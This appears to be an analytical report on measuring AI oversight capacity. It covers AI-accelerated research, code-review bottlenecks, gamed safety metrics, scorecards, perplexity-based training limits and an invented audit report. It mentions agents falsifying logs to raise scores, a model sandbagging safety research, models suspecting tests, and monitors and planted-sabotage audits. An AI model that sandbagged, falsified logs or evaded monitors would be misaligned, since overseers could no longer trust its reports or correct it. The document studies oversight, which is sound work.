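A published result should state the test conditions as well as the date. The 45 per cent for Mythos 5.2 is for a pre-release version with its safeguards off, in the weakest of the sandboxes, under a monitor that could not read its reasoning, and with refusals excluded. Changing any of these conditions could change the number greatly. A published rate should also include how often the model suspected it was being tested. Taylor and colleagues recommended in May that developers state which properties of a model their safety claims depend on, and forecast whether those properties will last. A company that relies on readable reasoning would then know to reconsider its claims when a new model needs less of it, even if the last test is only a month old.

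Bad results tend to stay relevant longer than good ones, because auditors who can't find a problem that a weaker model hides probably won't find it in a stronger one unless they get better methods or more access.

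## What a researcher's time is worth when AI does much of the work

A headcount stays roughly accurate for a year or two, but the way those people work may change a lot in that time. In 2022 a safety researcher with an idea for an experiment usually wrote the code, ran it, fixed it and drew the charts. In 2026 the same researcher may describe the experiment to several AI agents in the morning and spend the afternoon checking what they did. Under the OECD's rules, the researcher counts as one FTE in both years. Anyone who compares the two years' totals assumes that a year of one person's work was worth about the same in each.

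### How much of the research AI does

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, there were fewer agent-workdays than human workdays. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so an agent that makes no progress for eight hours adds as much to the figure as one that solves a hard problem in that time.

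Success rates come closer to measuring useful work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimated that in October agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks that researchers had given them and that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The average covers kinds of work with very different success rates. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of inference coding, or writing the code that runs a finished model.

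Agents that succeed at 46 per cent of tasks save less than 46 per cent of a researcher's time, because someone has to check every attempt. Suppose a researcher gives agents 100 tasks that would each take a person three hours, or 300 hours in all. If each attempt takes half an hour to check, checking takes 50 hours, and redoing the 54 failures takes another 162. The researcher has saved 88 hours, or 29 per cent. If each check takes an hour and a half, the total is 312 hours, which is 12 hours more than doing the tasks without agents. Longer tasks also need more attention along the way. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, people had to intervene at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

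IT之家 reports how Anthropic measured the share of its research that AI leads. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. One Claude model studied how people and AI carried out the work, and another rated AI's involvement on a scale from none to full autonomy. By August, Claude led about 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. More than 90 per cent of the work involved at least collaboration with AI, and none was fully autonomous. Using Claude to rate Claude is an obvious weakness, although a consistent bias would affect the estimated share more than its increase.

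These percentages aren't a sound basis for ranking the two companies, because OpenAI's covers tasks that researchers chose to delegate, while Anthropic's covers research and development as a whole.

### From faster work to faster progress

In its assessment of Anthropic, METR looked at the models the research produced, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica notes,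 though Anthropic's redactions keep outsiders from checking much of the evidence.

This is the pace of the company as a whole. If a company's models improve twice as fast while its research staff doubles, the average researcher may contribute no more than before.

Researchers can also work much faster without progress speeding up as much, because experiments still need computing power and time to run. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double the pace of AI progress. It says that a model from the AI Futures Project implies about eight times, and that Anthropic's own estimate implies about forty, which the post strongly doubts. By Redwood's guess, a researcher who works five times as fast equals five earlier researchers if one measures labour, but two if one measures progress.

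Asking researchers how much AI helps them is easier but unreliable. In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR (2025) found that software developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools made them faster. The 19 per cent figure is badly out of date, but the developers' misjudgement is still a reason to be cautious about self-reports. METR cited the difficulty of getting accurate answers when it criticised Anthropic's staff survey in May 2026.

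Researchers can also be right that they work faster and still overstate the benefit. Someone who makes 40 charts in the time it used to take to make four is working ten times as fast, but may need no more than six charts.

The trial has become difficult to repeat. METR (2026) reports that by February 2026, developers were avoiding work without AI, and many ran several agents at once, which makes it hard to time any one task. The sample is losing the people who would show what a researcher can do with 2022 methods.

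### Who checks the work

Writing code has sped up far more than checking it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports an eightfold increase in code per engineer and cautions that this overstates the gain in productivity. Human code review had become the constraint inside the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The reason is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about speeding up only part of a job. If AI makes a share p of the job s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

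1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project takes eight days of writing and two of review. If AI makes the writing eight times faster, the project takes three days instead of ten, which is 3.3 times faster. Review grows from a fifth of the project to two-thirds, so the job calls for different skills. Even if the writing took no time, the two days of review would limit the speed-up to a factor of five.

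Review also has to keep up with the volume of code. Another developer normally reads a proposed change before it goes into the product, so doubling the number of changes doubles the reading unless reviewers hurry or skip some.

Automatic tests don't fully replace manual review of an AI's code. When METR gave an AI agent some of the tasks from its 2025 trial, the agent's code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed a manual review. Today's agents are much better, but a company that relied on tests alone would still not know how often code that passes them would fail a review.

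When AI agents write changes faster, oversight can fall even if the number of reviewers stays the same. For example, a hypothetical company has 20 reviewers, each with 30 hours a week to check its agents' changes. Each review takes half an hour, so the reviewers can check 1,200 changes a week. Last year the agents produced 1,200 changes a week, and people read them all. This year the agents produce 2,400, so the reviewers can check only half of them.

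Suppose also that 5 per cent of changes are faulty and that a half-hour review catches 60 per cent of the faulty changes it covers. The company could respond in several ways:

| Situation | Changes people read each week | Faulty changes caught | Faulty changes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year, with 1,200 changes | 1,200 | 36 of 60 | 24 |
| This year, with 2,400 changes and the same reviewers | 1,200 | 36 of 120 | 84 |
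| 20 more reviewers | 2,400 | 72 of 120 | 48 |
| Reviews of 15 minutes that catch 35 per cent | 2,400 | 42 of 120 | 78 |
| An AI reviewer that picks the 1,200 most suspicious changes | 1,200 | 58 of 120 | 62 |

Hiring works best here, but it still leaves twice as many misses as last year, and the company would have to hire again each time its agents' output grew. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of AI, at customer prices, rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in the November report, and no company can train reviewers that fast. Halving review time helps only if reviewers keep more than half of their detection rate.

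The result for the AI reviewer assumes that it picks 80 per cent of the faulty changes. If it chose no better than at random, the company would catch 36, the same as without it. If it tended to miss the same kinds of fault as the model that wrote the code, and picked only 30 per cent of the faulty changes, the company would catch about 22. The company needs to plant known faults to find out what share the reviewer picks. It could also limit its agents to 1,200 changes a week, which would restore last year's coverage but give up the extra output.

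Anthropic already relies mainly on automated review. In August 2026 a monitor that checks agents' actions before they are carried out blocked about 0.002 per cent of more than a billion agent decisions, IT之家 reports. Another system examines finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which the 50 or so with the highest priority go to a person. At half an hour each, one person can read 50 transcripts in a week, but Anthropic would need nearly 1,700 reviewers working 30 hours a week to read all 100,000, more people than McAleese counted in the whole field.

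Whether 50 is enough depends on how well the system ranks transcripts. People could test the ranking by reading a random sample of the flagged transcripts that would otherwise go unread. If they read 300 and found nothing serious, the upper bound on the share of serious cases among the unread transcripts would be 1 per cent, or about 1,000 a week, which is still high. A sample of 3,000 with the same result would lower the bound to about 100 a week.

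People don't need to read every line, though. Chan and colleagues compare AI research tools to high-level programming languages, which let people write more complex software than they could in the low-level code that a processor runs. Programmers rarely inspect that low-level code, but software still behaves roughly as intended because the compilers that produce it seldom make mistakes. If AI agents become equally dependable, falling coverage will matter much less. They aren't that dependable yet, and unlike any compiler, some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified logs to get a better score.

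### Whether safety research speeds up as much

If AI multiplied everyone's work equally, the ratio of safety researchers to capabilities researchers (those who make models more capable) would still be as informative as it was in 2022. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear whether AI helps safety teams as much as other teams.

In the post *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) makes an optimistic case about safety tasks with a numerical score that anyone can verify, such as auditing games, where the referee knows the right answer. People could therefore delegate these tasks even to an AI they don't trust, and spend their own time working out which dangers matter, designing new measures and interpreting surprising results. The hundreds of automated investigations in *AuditBench* support part of this case.

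In its September report, OpenAI makes the related argument that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher. OpenAI adds that it can't assume progress in safety will keep pace.

One reason for that doubt, according to Chan and colleagues, is that safety is harder to measure than capabilities. A capabilities researcher can tell an agent to raise a model's score on a benchmark. A safety researcher can do the same with a test for deception, but a higher score may mean that the model has become honest or better at hiding deception. The agent could produce hundreds of apparent improvements a week, and the researcher would then have to work out which are real.

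Companies have also invested more in automating capabilities research than safety research. According to frmsaul, several benchmarks measure AI's ability to do capabilities research and some data companies sell training tasks for it, while the benchmarks for safety research cover only narrow parts of the field. The post names only two data companies that specialise in safety tasks, both small. It also notes that OpenAI caught GPT-6 Astra sandbagging on safety research tasks. If a model deliberately underperforms on safety research but not on capabilities research, safety teams get less help from it than capabilities teams do, and may blame the poor results on the difficulty of the problem.

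A company with 100 capabilities researchers and 20 safety researchers has a ratio of five to one. If AI triples the output of the capabilities researchers but raises that of the safety researchers by only half, the company gets the work of 300 people on capabilities and 30 on safety, a ratio of ten to one. It would need 40 safety researchers to get back to five to one in output, but its headcount ratio would then be 2.5 to one, which would make safety look unusually well staffed.

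Little evidence covers safety and capabilities research separately. In the one week that Anthropic measured, safety's share of computing power was about twice as large in the work that AI carried out as in research and development overall. This suggests that Anthropic's agents were working on safety as well as capabilities, though large training runs directed by people could account for the difference in shares.

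Both arguments are probably right about different tasks. AI should help a lot with building tests, running audits and searching for jailbreaks. It will help less with questions such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models, which frmsaul lists as hard to score. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track the difference with separate evaluations and staff surveys for safety and capabilities research. Randomised comparisons of people and AI would be more informative but take much more effort.

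### Why headcount could rise, fall or stay level

Employers will respond in different ways when AI makes each researcher more productive. A government institute with 40 people that must test 20 models a year could do the same tests with 20 people if AI doubled their output, or it might keep all 40 and test each model more thoroughly. An AI company with plenty of money may hire more people, because each one achieves more. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks, which would be a reason to recruit people who are good at those tasks.

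When an organisation has a fixed budget, spending on AI also leaves less for salaries. Suppose a non-profit has $12 million a year and employs 30 researchers at a full cost of $400,000 each. It then gives every researcher $200,000 of AI a year, which doubles their output. Each researcher now costs $600,000, so the non-profit can afford only 20, who do as much as 40 did before. Output has risen by a third, but a donor who saw only that headcount had fallen by a third might conclude that the organisation was in trouble.

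Researchers counted equally in a field total can have very unequal access to AI, even in the same year. At $2,400 a day, the median OpenAI researcher would use about $600,000 of AI over 250 working days, although OpenAI pays less than that to run its own models. A university group of ten would need $6 million a year to buy as much per person at list prices, and it still couldn't use the models that OpenAI keeps internal.

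Headcounts from different years are even harder to compare if AI has changed how much work each researcher does. McAleese counted about 300 technical safety researchers in 2022, and there may be about 800 now if growth has continued. If each researcher does as much work as in 2022, the field's capacity has grown 2.7-fold. If AI has doubled each person's output, capacity has grown 5.3-fold, and if AI has multiplied output by five, capacity has grown more than 13-fold. Nobody has measured this multiplier for safety researchers, and it affects the result more than all the disputes over who should be counted.

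The models that safety researchers study have also been changing faster. If METR is right, Anthropic's models progressed roughly as much in the past year as they previously did in two. Models now change twice as much during a safety project that takes twelve months because it depends on interviews or slow theoretical work. If AI doubles both a researcher's output and the pace of model development, the researcher does the same amount of work for each step in capability as before. Raising safety researchers' output therefore doesn't by itself narrow the oversight gap.

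Companies could make their headcounts easier to interpret by publishing how researchers spend their time. Chan and colleagues list this among the more feasible ways to track oversight. If 50 researchers spent 500 hours a week on review in 2024 and 300 in 2026, while their agents' output grew tenfold, the published hours would show a drop in review that the constant headcount would not. Review hours are also an imperfect measure, because a reviewer with good AI tools can get through more in an hour. The value of those hours still depends on how many planted faults the reviewer finds.

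## How each measure can mislead when it becomes a target

A company that published its review hours or detection rate would soon want those figures to improve, and better review is often the most expensive way to improve them. This has been less of a problem for McAleese's headcount so far, because no organisation has won a contract or avoided a fine by appearing larger in it.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

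The economist Charles Goodhart described the problem in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. Officials had found a fairly stable statistical relationship between interest rates and the demand for money, but it broke down when they tried to use it to control the money supply. Goodhart wrote that any such regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern put Goodhart's law in its popular form, writing that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

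In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people rely on a social indicator to make decisions, the more they will corrupt the indicator and distort the work it is supposed to monitor. In one of his examples, schools in Texarkana paid contractors according to how much pupils' test scores rose, and the contractors taught pupils the answers to questions on the test.

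Under Goodhart's law, a number stops predicting what it used to predict once it becomes a target. Campbell's law also covers the harm that targeting the number can do to the work being measured. A company that renames a department to raise its safety headcount makes the headcount less informative without affecting the work. But if its auditors spend their time practising on the kinds of flaw that appear in the official test, they may become worse at finding other kinds.

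### Staff, places and pledges

Suppose a government required a tenth of every AI company's technical staff to work on safety. A company with 1,000 technical staff, 60 of them in safety, would need 40 more. It could recruit and retrain people over a year, or move 40 engineers who filter spam and fix crashes into a department called AI Safety. Moving the engineers would raise the safety headcount by two-thirds, even if they kept doing the same work as before.

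Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to prevent the equivalent trick with computing power. They want a definition of capabilities work that companies can't avoid by reframing their activities, so they would rather count some harmless work as capabilities than let capabilities work escape the count. A regulator could likewise count all staff as non-safety unless the company proved otherwise. This would understate the number of people doing mixed work, but the company would gain nothing by renaming a department. The paper also treats activities that use little computing power as negligible, but that principle wouldn't carry over to staff, since a good theorist may use almost none.

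Training programmes can inflate their numbers while reporting them accurately. A programme with money for 60 twelve-week places could instead offer 120 six-week places. The number of places filled would double, but total training would stay at 720 weeks. Six weeks may be enough for some people, but a funder who pays per place will get short courses whether or not they are enough. The funder will also reward programmes for accepting applicants they would otherwise have turned down.

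In 2023, OpenAI pledged its alignment team 20 per cent of the computing power it had already secured. Most of this reportedly never arrived, but the pledge was also weak because it excluded any computing power the company acquired later. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units a year in 2023 and doubled its supply annually. On a generous reading, the team would get 20 units in each of the pledge's four years. That is 20 per cent of the company's computing power in the first year but only 2.5 per cent of the 800 units in the fourth. OpenAI could have kept its promise in full while the share that people remembered fell to an eighth of its original size. The company disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it.

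Auditing can fix the problem of unkept pledges. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their computing power and that third-party auditors verify the reports. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) includes an example disclosure that shows 64 per cent of computing power going to capabilities research and 4 per cent to other research, including safety. If OpenAI had published verified figures like these, outsiders would have learned of the shortfall from the first report instead of from journalists. But the auditors would have verified an input, so they could confirm that a thousand chips ran safety experiments all month without knowing whether anyone learned anything from the results.

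Safety staff can also reassure people merely by existing. In *Beware safety washing*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one contributor complains that people worried about AI have been "far too placated" by the safety teams at large AI companies. The complaint is hard to test, but it describes a harm that a headcount doesn't measure. If 50 safety researchers make outsiders less likely to demand an inspection, hiring them could reduce total oversight even if all 50 do good work.

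### Easy tests and selective results

A detection rate is harder to inflate than a headcount because somebody has to find the planted flaws. But the rate depends on which flaws the red team plants. Suppose auditors find 90 per cent of easy flaws and 20 per cent of hard ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, they would score 55 per cent. If nine-tenths of the flaws were easy, the same auditors would score 83 per cent. A company can inflate the rate this way without intending to cheat, because easy flaws are quicker to invent and a red team short of time will tend to produce more of them.

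Selective publication can have a similar effect. Auditors who find half of all planted flaws on average have a 17 per cent chance of finding at least seven in a test with ten. If they take five such tests and the company publishes only the best result, the chance that the published score is at least seven rises to 61 per cent, and the chance that it is at least eight is 25 per cent. The published score would be accurate, but a confidence interval calculated from that test alone would be misleading because it ignores the other four.

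Companies can prevent this by registering each test with an outsider before they run it and then publishing all the results. Publishing a result is difficult when it reveals how to defeat a monitor. In such cases the company could at least publish how many tests it ran and how many results it withheld.

### Safety benchmarks that measure capability

Even a fair, fully published test can measure the wrong thing. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything separate from general capability. They took dozens of models' scores on ordinary benchmarks, such as tests of knowledge and reasoning, and extracted the single component that explained most of the differences between models, which gave each model a capabilities score. They then calculated how strongly each safety benchmark correlated with that score.

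*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the team's own summary, reports a high correlation for around half of the safety benchmarks, including tests of truthfulness. A company could therefore train a larger model and present its higher truthfulness score as progress in safety, even if its safety researchers had contributed nothing. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing.

The improvement still benefits users, whatever caused it, because a model that knows more makes fewer false statements. But the correlation matters when someone wants to know what safety work added. Suppose a new model scores 75 on a safety test, and other models of equal capability average 74. The safety team can take credit for about one point, even if the company's previous model scored only 60.

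A benchmark can also correlate highly with capability and still be useful. If five increasingly capable models score 50, 51, 52, 53 and 54, the correlation is perfect, but greater capability has barely raised the score. A new safety method that lifted it to 80 would stand out. So a benchmark's correlation should come with its slope, the number of points that a given increase in capability adds. The correlations from 2024 also come from models that are now very old, and somebody should recalculate them before using them to discard a benchmark in 2026.

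Auditing games have a related problem when the auditors are AI agents. A stronger agent will probably find more flaws, so an organisation's detection rate can rise sharply as soon as it switches to a newer model. This is a real gain in the organisation's capability, unlike the truthfulness score in the example. However, the agents it has to oversee will often run on the newer model too, and a test against last year's models would measure the improvement in auditing but not the added difficulty of overseeing newer models.

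### Audits that check procedures

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, gave the classic account of empty auditing in *The Audit Society* (1997). Since the 1980s, auditing in Britain had spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much else. Power observed that auditors can't examine everything a hospital does, so they often examine its internal controls. They check that a procedure exists and that staff have filled in the forms. In response, the hospital creates procedures and forms that are easy to audit.

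Power thought auditing could go wrong in two ways. In what he called decoupling, the organisation gives the audit to a few specialists who satisfy the auditors while everyone else works as before. In colonisation, the audit reshapes the organisation, so that doctors or teachers come to value whatever leaves a good record. Either way, the audit reassures people without showing whether patients are safer. When a scandal shows that the audit failed, people usually demand more audits.

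A measure that becomes a target can mislead in many ways at an AI company. An auditor who visited OpenAI in June 2026 with a list of required procedures could have ticked the box for a monitoring tool. The tool did raise an alert on 27 June, but the hacking tests continued. To learn whether an alert had any effect, the auditor would have had to trigger one without warning and time the response.

The best reply to Power has since come from economists who measured what some audits changed. In a study published in 2007, Benjamin Olken followed more than 600 road-building projects in Indonesian villages. In some of them, chosen at random, the government raised the chance of an audit from 4 to 100 per cent. Engineers then took samples from the finished roads and estimated what the materials and labour had really cost. Guaranteeing an audit cut the share of spending that went missing by about eight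 percentage points. But officials also gave more of the jobs to their relatives, which suggests that some of the corruption moved to where auditors were less likely to look, much as Campbell would have expected.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. The auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. In a two-year experiment, some auditors were instead assigned to factories at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund, and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. They became 80 per cent less likely to report a factory falsely as compliant, and the factories reduced their pollution.

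These results are compatible with Power, who never claimed that every audit is empty. They suggest that audits work when somebody can go back and measure the road or the smoke. In AI oversight, planted problems make the same kind of check possible.

### Scorecards

Scorecards combine many kinds of evidence into a grade. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, publishes the AI Safety Index. For the July 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts graded seven leading companies using 33 indicators in six areas. The indicators ranged from benchmark scores and outside testing to whistleblowing policies and published safety research. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company got better than a D for its planning against existential risk.

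The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November, compares how ready 24 countries are to govern advanced AI, using 22 indicators in six areas. It draws on public information up to 31 August about matters such as each country's laws, institutions, standards and evaluation arrangements. Most countries did relatively well on institutions and worse on technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30 per cent (at most seven countries) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting risk incidents and near misses.

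Both scorecards record facts that bear on oversight capacity, but most of the facts prove little about ability by themselves:

| Item | What it proves about ability | What would prove more |
|---|---|---|
| A government safety institute | Somebody has the job of testing models | The institute's detection rate on planted problems |
| A funding programme | Researchers can apply for money | Methods from funded projects that helped auditors find more |
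| A published safety framework | The company has written down its intentions | A release that it delayed because of the framework |
| Published safety research | Staff can do research that others can read | Other groups getting the same results |
| A high safety benchmark score | The model did well on that test | A higher score than equally capable models |
| Outside testing before release | Outsiders had some access to the model | What they found, and what access the company refused |
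| A channel for reporting incidents | Reports have somewhere to go | The time from each incident to its discovery and repair |

Lacking an item on a national scorecard is often better evidence about a country's safety capacity than having it. A country with nobody to receive incident reports almost certainly can't learn from them, but a country with an office to receive them may still ignore them. The UK AI Security Institute would earn credit on almost any national scorecard, but in July 2026 a model it was testing attacked real people.

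Averaging the measures into one score makes the problem worse. For example, a company that scores 100 for written policies, 90 for staffing, 90 for publications and 20 for detecting planted sabotage averages 75. A second company that scores 60, 50, 50 and 80 on the same measures averages 60. The first company ranks higher even though it misses four-fifths of the planted sabotage, and it could raise its average further by publishing more papers. Setting a minimum score for each measure would prevent good paperwork from making up for poor detection.

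The World Internet Conference avoids part of this problem by reporting its six areas separately and warning readers not to treat the comparison as a ranking. A single average would have hidden its main result, that institutions are ahead of evaluation.

### A limit on training and a milestone for oversight

A proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, would give a measure of oversight far more influence than any scorecard. In *An Alien Mind*, a September essay, Pachocki (2026) argued that confidence in safety has to constrain how fast companies scale up AI. He reported that OpenAI's main method of checking its models, reading their written reasoning, was becoming less reliable. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November, Pachocki (2026) suggested that developers agree on limits to how capable their models may become, and that no developer cross a limit until people's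 ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a specified milestone.

The limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text during pretraining, the first stage of its training. At each point in a text, a model gives every possible next token a probability. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that really came next, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

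Lower scores are better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when OpenAI's models score about 0.68 to 0.70 on the company's own test, though he doesn't know what those capabilities will be. The score of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026).

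Perplexity led to a dispute about Goodhart's law within hours. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's. Suppose the log probabilities for a passage add up to −84 for both companies' models. If OpenAI's model divides the passage into 100 tokens and Anthropic's into 120, their scores are 0.84 and 0.70. Anthropic's model appears much closer to the limit, although both predicted the passage equally well. Dividing by the number of characters instead would correct this, and OpenAI staff answered that this adjustment isn't hard.

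Deliberate gaming would be harder to correct. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives any token containing Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite and it would be allowed under any limit, however capable it is otherwise. An auditor would notice this, but subtler versions are possible. Larsen and colleagues would have technical auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model briefly to bring out abilities the company had hidden. They still support the proposal, and think people would notice flagrant gaming and improve the standard.

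Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the data, published the equivalent curve for Anthropic's models and said he was eager to work on shared measures. But he cautioned that pretraining loss, another name for log-perplexity, has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and behave as assistants. For example, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability.

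Lorica also reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Companies could also use the wait to discover better training methods. This is an example of Campbell's law, because the limit would change how companies train models as well as the measured number. The objection seems right for a limit based on perplexity alone, but Pachocki's wording was "perplexity and other measurements", and he acknowledged that it omitted later training.

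The debate has focused less on the milestone, the part that would measure oversight. Headcount wouldn't work as the milestone, because a company could meet it by hiring. Pachocki's example, developing a successor to the monitors that read written reasoning, is better but incomplete, because the successor could work badly. A usable milestone would specify a result, such as catching at least 90 per cent of newly planted sabotage with few false alarms. To show that catch rate with 95 per cent confidence, overseers would need to catch 29 out of 29 planted problems, or at least 45 out of 46.

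*Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper by OpenAI researchers, proposes a score for how well people can monitor a model, which could be used as a target. Some of its tests change one thing, such as adding a hint to the prompt, to see whether the model's behaviour changes and whether a monitor notices why. The researchers leave out cases where the behaviour doesn't become more common, because there is no effect to notice. OpenAI warns that with few runs, a hint can appear to have an effect by chance when it had none. Such cases can dominate the overall score. A monitor could then pass or fail by chance, which is a good reason to require large samples when a company's next model depends on the result.

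Companies would also have a much stronger incentive to game a milestone than an ordinary audit, because a company that passed could start training its next model, perhaps months before a competitor. It might choose the tasks itself, repeat the test until it passed and interpret doubtful answers in its own favour. Pachocki's proposal doesn't say who would judge, as Larsen and colleagues note. Somebody other than the company would have to plant new problems each time and count every failed attempt. The judges would also need to set the pass mark above what the current model requires, because they would be deciding whether the company can train a more capable model, which nobody can test yet.

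Input measures are better suited to decisions about inputs. Larsen and Dean want companies to cap the share of computing power used for capabilities research. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. An auditor could check compliance with such a cap by tracking where the computing power went, without assessing how well anyone oversees it. Staff counts can likewise show whether an inspectorate has enough people for the visits the law requires. Neither figure could justify letting a company train a model that its overseers may not understand.

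### A specimen report

An organisation could publish its staffing and its test results together without combining them into a grade. In this invented example, Alder Audit checks the work of AI agents at a company whose current internal model is called Kestrel 3:

| Item | Alder Audit, November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Staff | 22 people, equal to 18 FTE |
| FTE by role | Code auditors 6, research auditors 2.5, model auditors 4, tool engineers 3.5, management 2 |
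| Model tested | Kestrel 3, internal version of 2 November, with its usual safeguards on |
| Dates of tests | 9 to 20 November 2026 |
| Access | Weights, activations, written reasoning, full agent logs and permission to train copies, but no training data or staff messages |
| Choice of tests | An outside red team planted new problems and kept them secret from the auditors |
| Tests registered and published | 3 of 3 |
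| Signs that the model suspected a test | In 31% of runs |
| Valid until | 20 May 2027, or until a more capable model goes into internal use |

The test results appear separately for each task, with coverage beside them:

| Task | Planted problems found | Detection rate (95% interval) | False alarms | Coverage in November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find backdoors in code | 32 of 40 | 80% (64–91%) | 4 of 40 | 5% of code changes |
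| Find sabotage in research | 6 of 20 | 30% (12–54%) | 5 of 20 | 10% of projects |
| Recognise sandbagging models | 4 of 10 | 40% (12–74%) | 2 of 10 | 3 of 4 internal models |

Alder found 42 of the 70 planted problems, or 60 per cent, but that figure doesn't describe any of its three teams. The sandbagging result is too uncertain to support a decision about releasing a model, because the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in eight to three in four.

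The two tables can also help Alder decide whom to hire. If real problems are spread evenly through the work, its code auditors catch about 4 per cent of all backdoors (5 per cent coverage times an 80 per cent detection rate), and its research auditors catch about 3 per cent of all sabotaged projects. Doubling the code team would take six more people and catch another 4 per cent of the backdoors, while doubling the research team would take 2.5 more and catch another 3 per cent of the sabotaged projects. Each new research auditor would therefore raise the share of problems caught by more than a new code auditor would, despite the research team's much lower detection rate. But research auditors also flagged a quarter of the honest projects, so hiring more of them would create more false alarms to investigate.
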